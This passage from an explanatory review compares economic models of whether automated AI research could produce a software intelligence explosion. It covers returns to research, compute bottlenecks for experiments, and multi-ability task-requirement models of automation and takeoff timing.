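Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Median capability returns are well below the baseline because the baseline values for k and s are towards the favourable ends of their ranges.

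Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result than the 49%. Capability returns stay above one, at about 1.4, if either k falls to 0.52 or s falls to zero while everything else stays at its baseline. If both happen, they fall to about 0.5. Faster progress on time horizons also makes little difference to the conclusion. Using the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November raises capability returns to about 4.1, but efficiency returns stay at 1.07.

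Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance across draws in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, and the weights determine whether it falls above or below the threshold. Inference prices alone suggest growth of 1.17 and returns of 1.4, while the estimate that excludes gains from running algorithms at larger scale suggests 0.09 and 0.1. If fixed chips prevent developers from using scale-dependent improvements, the lower estimate is more relevant, and a software intelligence explosion looks very unlikely.

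### What changes from a single returns figure

The best-known argument from a single returns figure is Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). It starts from AI that can do all of the research. No human tasks remain to impose a ceiling, so the only condition is that p is greater than d.

They estimate that language models became twice as efficient about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and about four for running them. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. Tadepalli lists their estimate of the returns to research effort as 1 to 4, Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate as 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6), and a separate estimate for computer chess as 0.83.

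Most of the difference between Eth and Davidson's result and Tadepalli's comes from the efficiency data. A six-month doubling time is a growth rate of 1.39 per year, and dividing that by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives returns of 1.6. Adding the capability condition has a smaller effect, lowering the share of draws with an explosion from 56% to 49%.

The split matters more for deciding which evidence is relevant. Eth and Davidson argue that capability gains, which are hard to measure, may have contributed more to software progress than efficiency gains. If a model combines both gains into one total, leaving out capability gains makes its forecast conservative. In Tadepalli's model, extra capability can't make up for efficiency returns below one. Part of this disagreement is over definitions, because Eth and Davidson count doing a task more competently as a capability gain and Tadepalli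 counts it as efficiency.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related criticism of models that define technology as efficiency. It says they describe "an efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion. It treats this as something of a lower bound because AI could also become more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can already do all the research, but while some tasks still need people, those tasks cap the labour explosion, so it isn't a lower bound.

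The same essay argues that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the feedback loop keeps getting faster. If every new AI takes three months to train, there are only four rounds of improvement a year, however large each one is. Tadepalli's equations don't include this training delay. Eth and Davidson accept that training time is an obstacle but expect better algorithms to shorten it.

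### Adding the loops instead of requiring both

Cunningham and colleagues keep one measure of capability and reach a different rule. They write AI labour as capability^γ × inference compute, so quality and quantity trade off at a constant rate. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 when Epoch AI's capabilities index is the measure, so one more index point adds as much AI labour as running 16% to 35% more copies. Enough copies of a weak AI can then replace a strong one, which is the implication Tadepalli wanted to avoid.

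Their condition for progress to accelerate without more chips or people multiplies three responses around the loop:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 index points. The response of research productivity to capability therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

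As a rough check, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain by about the end of that period. Even if that figure is accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, it means productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. In the surveys behind the AI Futures Project's August update, the productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff rose from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months. That rise would meet the 15% threshold if the index gained fewer than about eight points in that time. But surveys of how productive engineers feel are a poor measure of total research output, so the rise is a reason to collect better data rather than evidence that the threshold has been met. In a note for METR (2026), two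 members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version in which AI improves the efficiency of inference as well as training. They add the strength of this second loop to that of the main one, so loops with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 would together sustain the acceleration, though neither would alone. Under Tadepalli's rule, however, a shortfall on either margin eventually stops it.

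The two rules can be reconciled because Cunningham and colleagues describe the strength of the loops at a given moment, while Tadepalli describes where they lead. If AI's range of tasks stops widening, extra AI labour becomes less and less useful, and the inference loop fades out. Cunningham and colleagues read the NanoGPT results as a sign that this loop is already weak.

### Experiments as another limiting input

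Tadepalli's model assumes that chips are used only to run AI researchers, but laboratories also need chips to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If experiments are essential, a company with unlimited AI labour that can do every task could still be limited by how many chips it has for experiments.

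Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how much this matters. They assume that AI can replace every human researcher and that the number of chips is fixed. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour:

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for an explosion | Returns needed (p ÷ d) |
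|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | p > d | Above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | p × labour's share > d | Above 3, if labour's share is a third |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find | None is high enough if ideas get harder to find |

The one-third share comes from Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. At that share, none of the central estimates above would be enough for an explosion, though the top of Eth and Davidson's range and the top of Davidson and Houlden's would be.

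To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and tested how far the companies shifted from staff to chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. It was −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could afford. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments strict complements.

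Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant over time, and the estimate near zero may partly reflect that. The higher estimate falls to 0.89, below the dividing line, with a different way of calculating the price of compute.

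The deeper disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Suppose a company's chips allow 20 experiments a month, and better algorithms then cut by tenfold the compute needed for any given level of ability. Researchers can now run 200 experiments if they can learn what they need from AIs as capable as today's, but still only 20 if they have to test each idea in runs as large as the newest AI's. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to speed up experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, those gains don't help, because the largest training runs and the experiments benefit equally. Extrapolating from small experiments helps in the long run only if AI keeps getting better at it.

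Counting experimental compute as a research input also lowers the estimated returns to research. Tadepalli's baseline measures research input by staff alone, which gives growth of 0.86 a year. Including experiments raises this to 1.15, because spending on compute grew faster than headcount. Past efficiency gains then took more effort, so efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, and capability returns fall to about 2.6. Tadepalli uses 1.15 as the top of the range for research growth, so the simulations include this case, but they don't include the extra limit that a fixed number of experiments would place on future research.

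### One technology level, one scale of difficulty

Some of the model's other simplifications leave out ways an explosion could happen. The model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it has no separate route to an explosion through superhuman research taste. The automated share also approaches 100% without reaching it. If AI did all the research, the ceiling set by human tasks would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain.

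The growth rates also come from different periods. The one for staff starts in late 2022, while the one for inference prices covers April 2024 to November 2025. If hiring was slower than average in those 19 months, the calculation divides by too high a staff growth rate and understates the returns.

Efficiency may also improve unevenly, which a single growth rate can't show. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, cutting that one part's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, even though the early data suggested high returns.

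In Tadepalli's model, one technology level determines both the range of tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them. At the baseline values, every halving of the work left to people comes with a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency, whatever a laboratory works on. A company in the model can't spend a year making its existing AI cheaper without also widening the range of tasks it can do.

This makes Tadepalli's policy advice hard to assess within the model. Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to prevent an explosion could focus on efficiency, since reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would bring them to one at the baseline values. But a regulator who slowed technology as a whole would slow both margins. Slowing efficiency alone would require changing the relationship between the two, which the model treats as fixed. The wide interval for efficiency returns, 0.45 to 2.52, also makes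 it hard to know how strict a cap would have to be.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress depends only on the narrow ones. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows slowly, for example because other work requires data that better algorithms can't supply.

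In Tadepalli's model, AI research tasks still differ only in how long they take a person, so AI automates every two-hour task before any three-hour task, whatever skills they require.

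## Giving each task several requirements at once

A modeller can let the order of automation change by giving AI several separate abilities and giving every task a required level of each. Rewiring a house, for example, takes both knowledge of electrical rules and skilled hands. An AI that falls short on either can't do the job, however good it is at the other. A one-number model gives the task a single threshold, so it can't show which of the two is missing.

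### Two rules for combining abilities

Suppose AI has two abilities, reasoning and dexterity, at levels a₁ and a₂ on a logarithmic scale. Each task requires levels θ₁ and θ₂. The modeller then has to decide how the abilities combine. Under the all-requirements rule, AI can do a task only if it meets both requirements:

a₁ ≥ θ₁ and a₂ ≥ θ₂

Under the compensating rule, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other:

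w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ ≥ w₁ × θ₁ + w₂ × θ₂

The weights, w₁ and w₂, reflect how much each ability matters. Suppose a task requires level 3 of both abilities and an AI has levels 5 and 2. The AI fails under the first rule, but with equal weights it passes under the second, because its levels add up to 7 and the required levels add up to 6. The first rule suits the rewiring job, while the second suits an exam question on which a student who has forgotten a formula can derive it.

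If the two requirements are unrelated across tasks, the automated share under the all-requirements rule is a simple product. An AI that meets the reasoning requirement of half the tasks and the dexterity requirement of half can do a quarter of them. (The elasticity of substitution is a separate matter, because it describes how completed tasks combine into output.)

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Task requirements are spread evenly over four OOMs, and AI can do none of the tasks in year 0. Reasoning grows by half an OOM a year. Dexterity grows either at the same rate or at half that rate, and a task's dexterity requirement is unrelated to its reasoning requirement. Automation does not speed up research in the example.

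| Case | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks | All tasks | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | Year 1.6 | Year 4.0 | Year 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Both required, equal speeds | Year 3.6 | Year 5.7 | Year 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Both required, dexterity at half speed | Year 5.1 | Year 8.0 | Year 16.0 | 10.9 |
| Compensating, equal speeds | Year 2.5 | Year 4.0 | Year 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Compensating, dexterity at half speed | Year 3.4 | Year 5.3 | Year 10.7 | 7.3 |

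With two requirements and equal speeds, takeoff starts two years later than with one ability but ends at the same time, so it is shorter. Early gains automate few tasks because most tasks still have an unmet requirement. The first year adds less than 2% of tasks and the last adds 23%. A forecaster who saw 25% of tasks automated in year 4 and drew a straight line would expect full automation in year 16, but it would come in year 8.

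If dexterity grows half as fast as reasoning, AI meets every reasoning requirement by year 8 but can do only half the tasks. The other half require more dexterity, so full automation takes twice as long. An extra requirement can shorten or lengthen takeoff, depending on how fast the second ability grows relative to the first. The two effects cancel when dexterity grows about three quarters as fast as reasoning.

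Faster progress in the leading ability can also lengthen takeoff. If reasoning grows twice as fast while dexterity stays slow, AI can do 20% of tasks in year 3.6 instead of 5.1. It still can't do all of them until year 16, so going from 20% to 100% takes 12.4 years instead of 10.9. Under the compensating rule, the extra reasoning would also bring full automation forward.

### When several abilities collapse into one number

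A one-number model could reproduce every row of the table, including the dates. If dexterity always grows half as fast as reasoning, the level of reasoning determines the level of dexterity. Each task then has a single threshold, set by whichever requirement AI meets last, and AI becomes able to do the tasks in a fixed order. The AI Futures model's separate skill curves also move together, because one input drives them all.

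The one-number model fails when the relative speeds can change. Suppose designing a circuit board requires 3 OOMs of reasoning and 1 of dexterity, while assembling furniture requires 1.5 and 2. Under the all-requirements rule, the wait for each task is:

| Task | Equal speeds | Dexterity at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a circuit board | 6 years | 6 years |
| Assembling furniture | 4 years | 8 years |

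No single list of thresholds gives both orders. A modeller needs to model two abilities to compare a world that invests heavily in robotics with one that doesn't, but may need only one to forecast a single fixed path.

The compensating rule reduces to a single variable more easily. If every task has the same weights, the weighted sum of abilities is a single number, and the order of tasks stays fixed however unevenly the abilities grow. Effective compute already works this way, since a tenfold gain in software makes up for a tenfold cut in chips on every task. The order can change only if the modeller lets the weights differ between tasks.

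Strongly correlated requirements also fix the order in which AI automates tasks. If tasks that need more reasoning always need correspondingly more dexterity, they can be ranked from easy to hard, and AI automates them in that order at the pace of its weaker ability. If the requirements match perfectly and dexterity improves half as fast as reasoning, AI takes 12.8 years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, longer than in any case in the table. A forecaster who tracked only reasoning would get the order right but predict full automation eight years too early.

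When the speeds are equal, partly correlated requirements give a passage time between those for matched and unrelated requirements. For example, if half the tasks have matched requirements and half have unrelated ones, the passage takes about five and a half years.

### Which ability AI research needs

So far both abilities have grown at fixed rates. Once AI helps with its own development, the outcome depends on which ability AI research needs.

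Suppose AI research needs a lot of reasoning and almost no dexterity. AI can then take over most of the research while its dexterity still lags. If developers direct some of the extra research at dexterity, and that research succeeds, dexterity starts to catch up. In the half-speed case, most of this help would come around year 8, when AI meets every reasoning requirement, and it would shorten the eight-year wait that follows.

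If research needs the ability that lags, AI gives little help with research until late, and the lag persists. This could happen if the lagging ability is research taste rather than dexterity.

Faster research might also mainly improve the ability that is already ahead, for example because its results are easier to check. The gap between the abilities would then widen, and full automation would come no sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that either half of the feedback loop can fail. AI can improve at general tasks without improving at the research activities that hold development back, and more research may not produce better AI.

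Data from one task can also be useful for others. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) simulates an economy with such spillovers and finds that, when tasks are complements, stronger spillovers give automation a one-time boost but don't change its long-run pace. Automation still grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of time, so the period from year 10 to year 20 adds about as much as the period from year 1 to year 2. Shared data alone may therefore not be enough to close a gap between abilities, though better algorithms might close it.

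### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A modeller needs ratings of what tasks demand to replace invented numbers with real ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it takes a competent person. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

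The levels run from 0 to "5 or more", and the meaning of each step doesn't depend on which AIs anyone has tested. At level 3, roughly 1,000 people would have to try a question for a 95% chance that at least one got it right. At level 4, it would take 10,000.

An AI's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, measured on questions where no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI whose four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2. They predict that it will fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second ability is two levels short and, under the all-requirements rule, the surplus in the third doesn't help.

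They then tested how well the ratings predict success for 15 language models, training a separate statistical predictor on each model's results. The scores below are the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
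| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on new benchmarks, which are closer to the problem a forecaster faces. The method in the third row does fairly well without rating any specific abilities, so much of the predictive power has little to do with them.

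Predictions for new benchmarks are also worse for the strongest models. The score for GPT-4o falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while the score for OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues put this down partly to a shortage of very hard questions. (Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That isn't comparable with the table, which measures ranking and not the share of correct predictions.)

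The same data allow a rough test of the two rules. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues converted the gap between ability and demand into a chance of success, then combined the chances using different kinds of average. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of meeting one demand and a 10% chance of meeting another:

| How the chances combine | Result in the example | Average score across models |
|---|---|---|
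| Ordinary average | 50% | 0.741 |
| An average nearer the geometric mean | 35% | 0.757 |
| Geometric mean | 30% | 0.738 |

A rule that every requirement must be met would use the smaller chance, 10%, but Zhou and colleagues don't report a score for that rule. The best-scoring of the three averages lets a strong ability make up for a small part of a weakness. The scores differ too little to settle which rule to use. The questions are also all text, and in physical tasks a lack of manual skill may be much harder to make up for than a forgotten formula.

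The ratings give mixed evidence on whether several abilities can be treated as one. Most correlations between demands are low or moderate. Only two exceed 0.8, and both involve the ability to form new concepts and abstractions. But the correlations depend on which benchmarks researchers chose to include, and they could differ considerably in a sample of real jobs.

Different abilities respond to different inputs. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improves logic, abstraction and social understanding. A modeller could therefore give knowledge and reasoning separate growth rates, driven by separate investments. Within one model family, however, abilities may rise together. In the supplement to the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues describe research by Ruan and colleagues that breaks benchmark performance into several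 underlying abilities, each rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single capability variable may therefore be enough if a developer only scales up one design.

The ratings help predict which questions an existing AI will answer, but they don't show how fast each ability will grow. Predicting what an AI will do in 2030 requires those forecasts too, and 15 models that were available by early 2025 provide little data for them.

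### What job data can add

A forecast of the whole economy needs ratings of actual work rather than benchmark questions. The main source is O\*NET, an American database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities workers need. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) links its 52 abilities to 16 robot capabilities. The two abilities most closely related to robotics on this measure are cognitive: organising information quickly into patterns, and noticing when something is wrong. Precise control of machines comes third. Even physical work, then, seems to require several abilities at once.

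Researchers have for years used O\*NET to estimate exposure to automation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans that links published advances in AI to O\*NET's list of abilities. In 2017, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether 70 jobs could be fully automated, then extended those judgements to 702 occupations using nine skills that are hard to automate. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the resulting probabilities of automation range from 0.3% to 99%.

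Scores that average over a job's tasks can look very different, and they hide any single task that still requires a person. *Helping People Choose Careers* also recalculates a 2018 measure by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which averages the suitability of each job's tasks for machine learning. Across 923 occupations, the mean is 3.46 and the standard deviation is only 0.11, so almost every job looks about equally exposed.

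Most exposure scores also describe the AI available when they were made. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that these scores go out of date with each new model, whereas a profile of what a task requires can be compared with any present or future AI. That is the best argument for rating requirements. However, existing lists of abilities describe people, so they include physical abilities that a language model doesn't have and may leave out distinctions that matter only for machines.

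A simpler method is to rate each task against successive stages of AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses four stages and assesses, for each one, how much of an O\*NET task AI could complete alone, how much time it could save, and where people would keep an advantage. This gives modellers something close to a list of thresholds. But the method uses the same four stages in the same order for every task, so it keeps the assumption that capability is one-dimensional.

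Nobody has yet worked out how to convert an O\*NET rating into a level of AI ability. A job that requires average human dexterity may be far harder for a machine than one that requires excellent arithmetic. Without a conversion, job data can show which abilities jobs tend to require together, but not how many years apart AI will acquire them.

### Linked sectors with separate technologies

Modellers can also split technology by sector. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models each research sector as having its own technology, with progress in one sector making research in others more productive. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

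A model with one technology has a simpler condition. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can replace workers, so output depends only on technology and capital:

returns to research (p ÷ d) + response of output to capital > 1

If returns to research across the American economy are 0.32, growth explodes when a 1% increase in capital, which here includes AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68%. That condition can't be used to predict what happens when software research is easy to automate and hardware research isn't.

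A stripped-down example with two sectors shows what the links add:

growth rate of software = hardware^b₁ ÷ software^n₁

growth rate of hardware = software^b₂ ÷ hardware^n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ measure how strongly each sector slows itself down as ideas get harder to find, after allowing for any help it gives itself. The spillovers, b₁ and b₂, measure how much each sector helps the other. On its own, each sector slows down. Together they accelerate if

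b₁ × b₂ > n₁ × n₂

If n₁ is 0.2, n₂ is 0.5, b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is 0.4, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.10, so growth explodes. If software helps hardware research only half as much, perhaps because the work needs robots, the left side falls to 0.06 and growth fades. A forecast that covers only the software sector would miss both results.

Davidson and colleagues simulate a case, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes infinite within six years. If the simulation is right, an ability that lags in most of the economy need not prevent an explosion. However, the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so if that research needs the lagging ability, the six years don't start until AI has it.

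The network also works more like the compensating rule than the all-requirements rule, because a strong link can make up for a weak one.

### The price of extra dimensions

Adding a second ability means choosing a second distribution of requirements, a second growth rate, a correlation between the two requirements, and a rule for combining them. With 18 abilities, the modeller has to choose 153 pairwise correlations as well as a growth rate for each ability.

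Evidence about future tasks is scarce whichever model forecasters use, and it is harder to use when each task has several requirements. If AI fails at a task with two requirements, forecasters learn only that it falls short on at least one. To separate the two, they need other tasks that demand a lot of one ability and little of the other, but Zhou and colleagues found few such questions in existing benchmarks.

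The extra choices also make it easier to reach a wanted answer. In the worked illustration, with all abilities growing at the same speed, full automation arrives in year 8 however many unrelated requirements each task has. The length of takeoff varies enormously:

| Unrelated requirements per task | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 years |
| 2 | 4.4 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 1.9 years |
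| 18 | 8 months |

The bottom row isn't realistic, because real requirements overlap and many tasks need little or none of most abilities. But without disputing anything about effective compute, someone who expects a sudden takeoff could argue for three or four requirements per task, and someone who expects a slow takeoff could add a single ability that grows slowly.

A modeller can limit this freedom by choosing the abilities and rating the tasks before calculating any dates, and by keeping an extra ability only if it improves predictions on benchmarks not used to fit the model. A long list is currently hard to justify by that standard, because six of Zhou and colleagues' 19 ratings predicted success on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set.
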